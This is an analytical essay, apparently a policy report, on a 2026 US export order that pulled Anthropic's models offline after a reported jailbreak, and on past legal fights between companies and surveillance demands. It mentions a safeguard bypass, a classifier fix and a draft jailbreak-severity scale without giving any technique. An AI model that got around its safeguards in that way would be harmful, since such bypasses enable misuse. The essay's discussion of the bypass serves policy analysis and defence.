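Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

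The regulation covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented, but grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. Rozenshtein thought Commerce would have to defend the blanket ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. A judge would then have had to examine the technical dispute that the two sides had failed to settle.

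A more basic objection is that using a model may not be an export, because the user never gets its weights or code. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Those opinions were still on the department's website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that legislators think Commerce lacks that power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because Congress sometimes writes a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

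Commerce could answer that access to a model leaks its technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese labs do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* expects Commerce to use this argument and finds it weak. Under existing export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export.

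Rozenshtein suggested a theory that avoids this problem. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a hacking tool might count, and users plainly receive the model's answers. But Lutnick's letter applied the license requirement to the two models themselves and did not identify any dangerous category of answer.

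The order was easier to justify for foreign employees at Anthropic who handle the weights, but even that part may have been unwise. Rozenshtein warned that it could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

Critics also pointed to section 734.7 of the regulations, which exempts published software. Harvard Law Review thought the exemption could plausibly cover Anthropic because so many people could use Fable 5. This argument seems weaker the stronger the previous one is, because if users receive only the model's answers, Anthropic has not published the software. The exemption would help even less with Mythos 5, which only a small group could use.

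Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein had called the legal framework plausible on June 15, a day before the letter became public. The text of the rules favors the critics on ordinary users but goes against them on weights. A lab could still lose in court, because Congress left judges so little room to review export decisions.

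### A customer's lawsuit and questions from Congress

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government in federal court in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026), and signalled that it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Legion said in its complaint that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which was integral to its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

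Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case once the models were available again. One of its lawyers, Diana Shutzer, said the suit had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Legion's decision makes sense for a small company that had got its product back, but it left nobody with an ongoing injury in court to get that question answered.

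Four members of the House, two from each party, had written to Lutnick on June 18 with twelve questions (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide. They noted that section 4817 sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies, and asked whether Commerce had followed it.

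Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, partly answered this in July, when he told a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Commerce does not need their formal approval to send an is-informed letter. That may be how the letters normally work, but it does not settle whether the process in section 4817 applied, since Lutnick had also cited that section.

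Kessler also denied that the order was "based on a phone call". He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that does such evaluations. Government testers had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, so officials already knew something about them on June 11. But they had only about a day between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter to evaluate the jailbreak itself.

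### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff arrived in Washington the weekend after the shutdown and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan summarize, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model.

On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, and the permission covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. He kept the right to change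 the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

The June 26 letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. Commerce could vet a hundred organizations but not the general public, so for Fable 5 it had to rely on the safeguards. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public on July 1.

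Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists jailbreaks in general. The classifier also interrupts more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic did not say how many more. Those interruptions were worth accepting if the bypass was a serious security hole, as officials said, but they added little safety if it exposed only routine defensive work, as the company said.

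Lutnick's June 30 letter also recorded three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose a license requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm had represented Legion, so it was not neutral, but its criticism follows from the terms it quotes.

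Anthropic gave more detail about what it would do. Besides giving officials earlier access to new models, it promised to tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, to let them test each new safeguard, and to send them its reports on attackers before publication. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft has four criteria:

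- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to make use of it
- how easily someone could discover it

Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests were right. Both sides would have known from the scale which tests to run, though it would not have ended the argument on June 12.

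Many of these promises were easy for Anthropic to make, because it already tested models with the government and had said that officials should be able to block unsafe ones. But it had asked for a process set out in law, with fair procedures and technical evidence, and instead got an arrangement that one cabinet secretary can revise by letter.

### What ended the order

Anthropic's public protest did not end the order by itself. The company made its technical case to officials by phone before the letter arrived and published it that night, but four days later the talks were at an impasse. Officials never announced that they had come to agree with Anthropic's case. Legion's lawsuit had barely begun when Lutnick relented, and there is no sign that it influenced him.

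The technical change fits the evidence better. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said on June 13 that the administration wanted Fable 5 back once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Anthropic fixed it, and Lutnick cited safeguards when he allowed Mythos 5 to return. But the new classifier fell well short of the unbreakable safeguards that officials had reportedly demanded. During two weeks of talks, they accepted a fix for one known flaw and promises about future ones. Negotiation probably persuaded officials to accept less, and Anthropic's tests may have helped by convincing specialists that the original finding was less alarming than it had seemed.

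Personal relations may have mattered too. Officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had been dismissive, and one person familiar with their thinking said the solution might just be an "attitude fix". Lutnick addressed his letters of June 26 and June 30 to Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, though the original order had gone to Amodei. Spencer Fane took this as a sign that the two sides had negotiated around a personal conflict.

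Both sides also had reasons to settle quickly. Anthropic had filed confidentially to go public at a valuation of $965 billion, and investors would have had to price in the risk that the government could turn off its best product. For the government, a long shutdown threatened confidence in American AI. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reported a warning from Deutsche Bank strategist Jim Reid that anything more than a brief interruption would be bad news for US technology firms.

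Some of the damage to that confidence may outlast the order. Al Carns, a member of Parliament, said British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others can unplug the infrastructure they control. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Nolan that the order could put safety at risk by discouraging labs from being open with the government about their models. If a lab expects a report of a flaw to lead to a shutdown, it has a reason to look less hard for flaws or to keep quiet about them.

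No judge decided that Commerce can treat access to a model as an export, and Anthropic did not weaken the critics' arguments by obeying, so the next lab to receive such a letter can raise all of them. But Commerce showed that it could get a frontier model withdrawn worldwide in an evening, and it gave up none of the power it claimed. Mayer Brown warned that the same reasoning could extend to many other cloud products, especially security tools that attackers could also use. An untested order of this kind favors the government because each company that receives one has strong reasons to settle before a court can rule.

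### The request to OpenAI

Two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the White House offices in charge of cybersecurity and science policy made a softer demand of OpenAI, asking it to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the US government had asked an American lab to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A person familiar with the matter said officials acted because GPT-5.6 had abilities like Mythos's and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards.

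The request had no evident legal force. On June 2 Trump had signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework, under which labs could give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models, and ruled out mandatory licensing or clearance for new models. Quartz (2026) observed that the limits on GPT-5.6 went further than this framework, since the government ended up deciding who could use the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer. The first group had about 20 partners, according to an earlier report in Quartz (2026).

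OpenAI agreed but said openly that it disliked the arrangement. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), which OpenAI published on June 26, argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. The company said it went along because this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks. It sent technical experts to Washington while CAISI tested the model. Late on July 7, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would be available to everyone two days later.

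OpenAI complied under protest with a request it was free to refuse. Its limited release lasted 13 days, while Fable 5 was offline for 18. OpenAI did not have to withdraw a product people were already using, and it received no letter threatening new controls. Its quieter approach may partly explain the better outcome, but its position was also easier. It had shown the government the model before launch, nobody had reported a jailbreak to the White House, and customers did not yet depend on GPT-5.6. OpenAI had also just seen what happened to a competitor that turned down a request, although a source told Axios that it had been working with the administration on the release since before the Fable 5 order.

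A White House official later objected to reports that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. But at the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward under a voluntary framework. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of labs that ignored the framework, and that companies now knew this. A lab can still lawfully refuse a request like the one OpenAI received, but a letter like Lutnick's may follow.

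## How Yahoo, Qwest and Lavabit answered secret surveillance demands

Companies that receive surveillance demands usually cannot publish their objections, as Anthropic could on the evening the export order arrived, so they object in private or in a closed courtroom. The telephone company Qwest, the internet company Yahoo and the small email provider Lavabit each received a demand that its executives considered unlawful or dangerous. Qwest turned down an informal request. Yahoo refused until a court ordered it to comply, then obeyed while it appealed. Lavabit's owner stalled through nearly six weeks of court orders, gave in when a judge began fining him, and closed the company.

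### Qwest, AT&T and the phone records

In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to collect certain calls, emails, and phone and internet records without warrants. The *NSA IG Report*, a leaked 2009 draft by the agency's inspector general, says NSA staff told companies that helping was voluntary. It identifies the companies only by letter. Three agreed within days. Company F asked for the attorney general's written assurance that the program was legal, and in the end stayed out because it feared lawsuits. Company E's chief executive agreed to help, but its general counsel later decided against it.

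Qwest also declined. A lawyer for its former chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, told the Associated Press (2006) that the government had asked for customers' phone records in the fall of 2001 without a warrant or the surveillance court's approval. Nacchio concluded that handing them over would violate the Telecommunications Act. The requests continued until he left in June 2002, and his successor ended the talks in 2004, according to USA Today, cited in Fox News' *Ex-Qwest CEO Balked at NSA's Request for Records*. USA Today had its own unnamed sources for the refusal, so the evidence for it does not come only from Nacchio.

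The evidence that Qwest suffered for refusing is much weaker. ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reports that in court filings unsealed in 2007, Nacchio claimed he had already rejected an NSA proposal on February 27, 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, and that the government then denied Qwest contracts. He made the claim while fighting insider-trading charges, and it supported his defense that he had expected secret government contracts when he sold his shares. A jury convicted him in April 2007. LawFuel called the claim hard to assess because the filings were heavily redacted and the NSA would not comment.

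If officials punished Qwest, they did so by withholding contracts that outsiders could not see. Anthropic was in a better position to prove retaliation in 2026 because Trump and Hegseth gave their reasons in public.

AT&T took the opposite course. When USA Today exposed the collection of phone records, AT&T said it had an obligation to assist government agencies, while Verizon and BellSouth denied handing over calling data, according to Michigan Public's *Phone Companies Distance Themselves from NSA* (2006). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, had already sued AT&T on behalf of its customers in *Hepting v. AT&T*. The suit relied on documents from Mark Klein, a retired technician, about a room in San Francisco where AT&T copied internet traffic for the NSA. In July 2006, Judge Vaughn Walker refused to dismiss the case and wrote that no reasonable company could have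 believed the alleged dragnet was legal. The Stored Communications Act sets a minimum award of $1,000 for each person entitled to recover, so AT&T could have owed $10 billion if ten million customers had won.

In July 2008, Congress ended that risk with the FISA Amendments Act. The act required courts to dismiss a suit if the attorney general certified that the company had acted on a written request saying the program was lawful and authorized by the president. Supporters argued that the companies had trusted official assurances in an emergency. Opponents replied that the suits were the best chance of a ruling on the program itself. Walker dismissed dozens of cases in 2009, and an appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011.

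AT&T therefore paid its lawyers but no damages. It could not have counted on this in 2001, and the official assurances were less reliable than they seemed. In March 2004, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the bulk collection of internet records was illegal. The NSA's next letters to the companies cited the approval of the White House counsel instead of the attorney general, a change that a careful general counsel would have questioned.

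After the press revealed the program in December 2005, one provider told the NSA that it would rather have a court order. The surveillance court issued one in May 2006 that gave the agency essentially the same power to collect phone records in bulk. The provider gained legal protection, but the NSA kept collecting its customers' records.

An AI lab that receives an informal request can also ask for a formal order, and gains similar protection if a judge issues it. But the government may reply with an order that no judge has reviewed, as it did with Fable 5.

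### Yahoo's refusal and the doubling fine

The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the attorney general and the director of national intelligence order communications providers to help monitor people reasonably believed to be abroad, including Americans. The government did not need a judge's approval for each target. Before any order arrived, Yahoo's lawyers told officials that the company would want a court ruling first, according to the *Declaration of Matthew G. Olsen* (2008), sworn by a Justice Department official who handled the dispute.

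Yahoo received its directives on November 8, 2007, and refused in writing the same day. Its lawyer, Marc Zwillinger, argued that warrantless surveillance of Americans could violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. He also objected that the Act provided only limited court review, which could come after the surveillance had begun, and that its immunity for companies expired in February 2008, while a directive could last a year. A court order would carry its own immunity, which was valuable because phone companies were facing lawsuits.

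On April 25, 2008, at the government's request, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered Yahoo to carry out surveillance. Yahoo appealed, asked for a stay, and said it would not start the surveillance until the court had ruled on the stay. The Department of Justice's *Government's Motion for an Order of Civil Contempt* proposed a fine of at least $250,000 a day, doubling every week, if the court denied the stay and Yahoo still did not begin within 24 hours. After four weeks, Yahoo would have owed at least $26.25 million.

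| Week | Daily fine | Total owed by the end of the week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250,000 | $1.75 million |
| 2 | $500,000 | $5.25 million |
| 4 | $2 million | $26.25 million |
| 8 | $32 million | $446.25 million |
| 14 | $2.05 billion | $28.67 billion |

If the fine had taken effect, it would have been in its fifteenth week when the review court ruled, and Yahoo would have owed more than $40 billion. Even a very rich company cannot wait out a fine that keeps doubling. According to the NZ Herald, the Justice Department later said it had only wanted compliance with a lawful order and had sought penalties only after Yahoo had litigated. Yahoo had in fact had five months to argue its case before the department sought them.

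The surveillance court refused the stay on May 9. Yahoo (2008) reported to the court that it began complying on May 12, the day its lawyer received the order, so the proposed fine never took effect.

On August 22, 2008, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review ruled against Yahoo. Judge Bruce Selya's opinion, *In re Directives*, recognized a foreign-intelligence exception to the warrant requirement. He compared it to the exception that lets schools test athletes for drugs, because in both cases the purpose goes beyond ordinary policing and a warrant would get in the way. The surveillance still had to be reasonable, and Selya found that it was, partly because the attorney general had to find probable cause that an American target abroad was an agent of a foreign power, and because each approval lasted at most 90 days. Yahoo had warned of abuse and error, but Selya wrote that it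 had "presented no evidence of any actual harm".

Yahoo had little chance to find such evidence. Its lawyers recount in ZwillGen's *Highlights from the Newly Declassified FISCR Documents* (2014) that the government gave the judges a classified appendix longer than the file it shared with Yahoo, and that they did not see the appendix until 2014. They had security clearances and asked for a version redacted to that level, but the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court did not order the government to provide one. Selya also accepted the government's assurance, which Yahoo could not test, that it kept no database of messages it had collected incidentally from Americans.

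Yahoo did win one point when both courts rejected the government's argument that a provider could not assert its customers' Fourth Amendment rights. The courts reasoned that Congress had let providers challenge the legality of a directive without limiting the grounds. ZwillGen argued that if providers could not assert those rights, nobody could have challenged the surveillance until prosecutors used the results against a defendant.

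The FISA Amendments Act added further safeguards. A judge now had to find that an American target abroad was an agent of a foreign power, as the Department of Justice pointed out when it released the file. But Congress passed that law six weeks before the review court ruled, so those safeguards can't be credited to Yahoo's appeal. The defeat also helped the government with other technology companies. With the court's permission, officials showed them documents from the case to persuade them to comply, according to ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine*.

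Yahoo obeyed while it appealed, which protected the company better than its users. Even if it had won in August, no judge could have restored the privacy of three months of collected messages. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, got Fable 5 back when the export order ended. A lab should therefore push harder for a stay when obeying would expose people's conversations than when it would only take a product offline.

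A lab that received a directive for stored chats could do almost exactly what Yahoo did, but a lab that objected to how an agency used its model would find that harder. If an agency used Claude to analyze Americans' location records, for example, those Americans might have no connection to Anthropic, and no similar statute lets a lab go to court on their behalf. The lab would have to sue over an injury of its own, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon excluded it.

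### Why the appeals court did not decide Lavabit's case

Lavabit, an email service that advertised its privacy, had more than 400,000 users. On June 28, 2013, a magistrate judge ordered it to let the FBI install a device that would record the metadata of one user's email, such as senders, recipients and login times, but not the contents. The court sealed the user's name, but documents released later identified him as Edward Snowden, the NSA contractor who had just leaked files on the agency's surveillance.

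Traffic to and from Lavabit's servers was encrypted, so the device was useless without the company's private keys. Lavabit used the same five key pairs, one for each email protocol, for all its customers. An order about one person therefore threatened every customer's privacy, because anyone who held a private key could read other users' traffic too.

Ladar Levison, who owned and ran the company, told agents he would not defeat his own system, then ignored their requests to talk for 11 days. On July 13, he offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000 and deliver it at the end of the order's 60 days, or from time to time as his schedule allowed. The FBI wanted the data in real time and had no way to check what he supplied. It would have found it harder to turn down a prompt offer of live data that agents could verify.

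Levison let the FBI install the device in July but kept the keys. On August 1, a judge ordered him to hand them over by the next afternoon. He delivered them as 11 pages of largely illegible 4-point type. The judge then imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, and two days later Levison supplied usable keys and shut Lavabit down. By then the government had lost six weeks of data on its target.

Lavabit appealed the contempt ruling. It argued mainly that the metadata law required it only to help install the device, and did not let a court demand keys that protected every customer. Judge Steven Agee's opinion in *In re Under Seal* (2014) upheld the ruling without deciding whether this argument was correct, because Lavabit had not raised it before the trial judge. At the July hearing, where he appeared without a lawyer, Levison had said only that surrendering the keys would compromise all the secure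 communications on his network. Agee treated this as a statement of personal preference because it gave no legal reason why the court lacked the power to demand the keys.

Lavabit's lawyer had filed a motion against the government's separate search warrant for the keys, arguing among other things that it was too broad under the Fourth Amendment, but the motion did not mention the metadata order. Because the judge had relied on both documents, either was enough to support the contempt finding, so the appeals court did not rule on the arguments against the warrant. Lavabit had also conceded in August that the government was entitled to the information it wanted.

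An appeals court can sometimes correct an obvious error that nobody raised at trial, but Lavabit did not argue that the error was obvious. Agee also rejected its plea to consider the issue because it mattered to the public, reasoning that courts should avoid deciding important questions on an incomplete record. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Upholds Contempt Against Lavabit* noted that the ruling gave little indication of how the court would have ruled on the keys, so Lavabit's months of resistance left the next provider without an answer.

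If a company wants an appeals court to hear its objections, it has to give the first judge its legal grounds in writing for every order it disputes. If the government relies on two laws, the company must answer both. It should also limit its concessions, for example by accepting that the FBI may have one user's metadata while denying that the law covers its encryption keys. It should raise any objection to a new order at once. Even Yahoo, with experienced lawyers, raised one privacy concern only at oral argument, and Judge Selya warned that this might have been too late.

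This rule applies to AI labs almost unchanged. Courts often apply a similar one to agency orders and refuse to hear arguments that a company did not first make to the agency. Making an argument in a press statement does not preserve it for court. Anthropic's public protest in June did not dispute Commerce's power over remote access to a model. That omission did no harm because Anthropic did not sue, but in a lawsuit the company would have had to raise the argument from the start.

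AI labs can also face the problem Lavabit had with its shared keys. A lab that stores each customer's conversations separately can answer an order about one user without exposing the rest. If a lab can comply only by weakening a safeguard for everyone, it should be able to show the judge why and offer a narrower method that the government can check.

### Gag orders and what companies may disclose

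Levison could not tell his customers why he was closing Lavabit. He wrote on its website that he would not become "complicit in crimes against the American people" but did not describe the orders. When a company is under a gag order, customers, outside experts and legislators may not know there is anything to dispute.

Companies have tried to fight gag orders by withholding the data demanded. In January 2023, prosecutors obtained a warrant for data from Donald Trump's Twitter account and an order forbidding Twitter to tell anyone about it. According to the D.C. Circuit (2023), Twitter said it would not comply with the warrant until a judge had reviewed the gag order. The trial judge set a fine that started at $50,000 a day and doubled daily, and Twitter owed $350,000 by the time it complied. The appeals court upheld both the gag order and the fine. A lab in this position should hand over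 what a valid warrant requires and contest the gag order separately.

That approach has won companies some freedom to disclose the demands they receive. In 2013, Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and others asked the surveillance court for permission to publish how many national security demands they received. They settled with the Justice Department in January 2014 for the right to publish ranges, such as 0 to 999, and Congress wrote similar ranges into the USA Freedom Act in 2015. Twitter sued for the right to give more exact figures and lost in 2023. Microsoft had more success against open-ended gag orders in criminal investigations. It sued in 2016 and dropped the case in 2017, after the Justice Department told prosecutors to limit most gag orders to a year.

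Yahoo had to wait much longer to talk about its case. The review court published a redacted opinion in January 2009 that left out the company's name. When Snowden's leaks in 2013 named Yahoo as a participant in PRISM, an NSA program for collecting data from internet companies, the company could not tell the public that it had fought. It asked the court to release the file to show that it had "objected at every stage of the proceedings", as quoted by York University. The government released many of the documents on September 11, 2014. Yahoo's lawyers had expected to wait 25 years.

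For most of that time, outsiders could not examine the legal reasoning either. In *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, Donohue (2021) counted only six public opinions of the surveillance court and its review court from 1978 to 2012. By early 2021, there were 88. Secrecy served a purpose, since a target who learns of surveillance can switch to another service, but it also left judges to weigh the government's claims without help from independent experts.

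Nobody could publicly scrutinize the government's demands on Yahoo in 2008. Anthropic's two disputes were far more open. Katie Moussouris could read Amazon's report and criticize the export order, and members of Congress could question Lutnick while the order was still in force. A lab should not expect this openness when investigators want its users' conversations, because the secrecy laws that applied to Yahoo may also apply to the lab.

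A lab that keeps fewer records has less to hand over under a secret order, but deleting records also makes safety work harder. Anthropic keeps 30 days of Fable 5 traffic for this work, and an investigator with a valid order could obtain it too.

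## How Apple resisted demands to weaken encryption

Apple designed the iPhone so that, unlike Lavabit's owner, it had no keys to hand over. In 2016 the FBI therefore got a court to order Apple to write software that would help it get into a phone. Apple fought the order until the FBI found another way in. In 2025 Britain secretly told Apple to keep the ability to read its customers' cloud data, and Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption there.

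### How encryption shuts out the company that sells it

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. An iPhone computes its key from the owner's passcode and a secret number built into the chip, so anyone guessing passcodes has to try them on the phone itself. End-to-end encryption protects data that leaves the phone by keeping the keys only on the users' own devices, so the company that carries a message or stores a backup cannot read it, even if a court orders it to.

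A company can build in a way around its encryption, such as a spare key or a program that switches off a phone's defenses. But a thief or corrupt employee with a copy of either can do what the FBI can do, and other governments can demand the same help once they know the company can give it. Supporters of access reply that companies already guard equally dangerous secrets, including the keys they use to approve software updates.

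### The San Bernardino iPhone

On December 2, 2015, Syed Rizwan Farook and his wife killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone 5c that Farook used for his job with the county. The phone was locked. It imposed longer and longer waits between passcode guesses and could erase its data after ten wrong ones.

On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym used the All Writs Act to order Apple to help the FBI. She had not heard from the company first, according to Weintraub's *Apple Argues It Should Not Be Compelled to Write Software* (2016). The order required Apple to supply software that would disable the iPhone's auto-erase function and the delays between passcode guesses, and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. An iPhone needs about 80 milliseconds to check a guess, so a computer could then try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 14 minutes, or all one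 million six-digit codes in about 22 hours.

The FBI could not do this alone because an iPhone rejects system software that lacks Apple's digital signature. Apple estimated that the job would take six to ten engineers two to four weeks, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order* (2016).

Pym had given Apple time to object, and Apple filed its objections on February 25. So it never disobeyed an order that a judge had refused to suspend, and it never faced a contempt fine like Lavabit's. Its lawyers included Marc Zwillinger, who had represented Yahoo in the surveillance court.

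Apple (2016) argued that Congress had left no gap for the All Writs Act to fill. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) makes phone carriers build wiretapping into their networks, but it does not let officials dictate how companies design their equipment. Congress had since debated wider powers but had not passed any. Apple also argued that the government could not force it to write code, because code is speech.

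Apple's practical objection was that the software would be used more than once. In its motion, quoted in ABA Journal's *Apple moves to vacate court order requiring it to develop software*, Apple predicted that if Pym's order stood, another prosecutor would ask for the same thing within days. Unsealed court records supported this prediction by showing that Apple had received at least 15 requests to unlock iPhones in five months, as Good Morning America reported. Cyrus Vance, the Manhattan district attorney, said his office alone had 175 phones it could not open.

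In the US Department of Justice's *Government’s Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), prosecutors called the order modest and said Apple could spare six of its 100,000 employees for two weeks. The county owned the phone and had agreed to the search. The software would run only on that phone, and Apple could keep it at its headquarters. Prosecutors blamed the burden on Apple's decision to sell phones that police could not search even with a warrant, and they cited an appeals court ruling that had let a judge order a company to program a computer.

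Both sides were partly right about the software. A program tied to one phone's serial number, even if stolen, would not open a second phone unless Apple signed a new version. The greater danger was repeated orders for new versions, which would have turned an emergency tool into one Apple's staff used every week.

Prosecutors also argued that possible future harm to other people did not count as a burden on Apple. The same argument could be used against AI labs, whose safety objections are nearly always about harm to other people. If courts weigh only the company's own time and money, a rich lab will struggle to show that any order is too burdensome.

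On February 29 another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in Brooklyn, refused a similar request in a methamphetamine case. He held that prosecutors could not use the All Writs Act to gain a power that Congress had considered and not granted. The phone in his case ran older software, so Apple could extract its data without writing new code, as it had done for investigators dozens of times. Orenstein had therefore refused a less demanding request than the one Pym had granted, but his decision did not bind her. The government dropped its appeal in April after someone supplied the passcode.

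### Whether the FBI had run out of options

Pym had scheduled a hearing for March 22. The day before, prosecutors told her that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way into the phone. A week later they reported that the FBI had the data and asked her to cancel the order. The Washington Post later identified the outside party as Azimuth Security, a small Australian company. Senator Dianne Feinstein put the price at $900,000.

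FBI Director James Comey had told Congress on March 1 that the bureau needed Apple's help. The US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) concluded that this was true when Comey said it, but that the FBI had not tried everything. The unit in charge of the phone had asked colleagues what techniques they already had, but had not asked them to check with their outside vendors.

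The head of a second unit, which handled classified hacking tools, believed those tools were off limits in criminal cases. He started calling vendors only after a managers' meeting on February 11, five days before prosecutors went to court. He knew that one vendor had developed nearly 90% of a method for that model of phone but had set the work aside. By his account, he asked the vendor to finish, and the vendor came forward on March 16. The FBI disputed this and told the inspector general that the vendor had developed the method on its own initiative.

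The digital-rights group EFF thought the findings supported its suspicion that the FBI had wanted a legal precedent more than the data. There is some evidence for this. The head of the first unit admitted he was frustrated when the case collapsed, and asked his colleague why he had brought in a vendor. Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, worried that the frustrated unit chief had kept quiet about a solution in order to win a ruling against Apple. But the inspector general found no sign that anyone had hidden a working method, and one unit chief's complaint does not establish what the bureau's leaders wanted.

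The FBI had also closed off an easier way to get the phone's data. Apple had already given the FBI older backups from iCloud, Apple's online storage service, and the phone might have made a new one if agents had connected it to a network it had used before. But the county had reset the iCloud password at the FBI's request, which prevented this. Comey conceded that the reset was a mistake.

The New York Telephone test depends partly on whether investigators need the company's help, so a lab that receives such an order should ask the government to state under oath which other methods it has tried and whether it has asked outside firms for help.

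Because prosecutors withdrew, no appeals court decided whether a judge can use the All Writs Act to make a company write software, whether that would be compelled speech, or whether harm to other customers counts as a burden. If a judge ordered a lab to retrain a model, the lab could raise all three questions again.

### Britain's notices about iCloud

Apple could give the FBI those iCloud copies because it held the keys to them. In December 2022 it introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys for backups, photos, notes and some other data only on the user's devices. Apple still holds the keys for mail, contacts and calendars.

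On February 7, 2025, The Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a technical capability notice. According to Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, the notice required Apple to be able to provide data protected by the setting from anywhere in the world. British law forbade Apple to confirm that it had received the notice. Later that month, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said that existing users would eventually have to turn it off. It did not say why, but said that it had never built a backdoor and never would.

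Apple also went to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the British court for complaints about surveillance. The Home Office asked the tribunal to keep even the existence of the case secret. The judges refused in April 2025, and campaign groups including Privacy International and Liberty soon brought their own case.

Pressure from American officials seems to have changed the notice. President Trump compared the demand to something China would do, and Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, ordered a legal review. In July a British official told the Financial Times that the Home Office was "basically going to have to back down". On August 19 Gabbard announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a backdoor to Americans' encrypted data.

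Britain then reportedly issued a second notice in September. It is believed to cover only British users, according to Privacy International's timeline, as cited in anoni.net's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Two senior British officials told the Financial Times that Washington was no longer pressing them to withdraw the demand. If these reports are right, American pressure helped Americans but did little for people in Britain, as one would expect given that Gabbard had objected on behalf of Americans.

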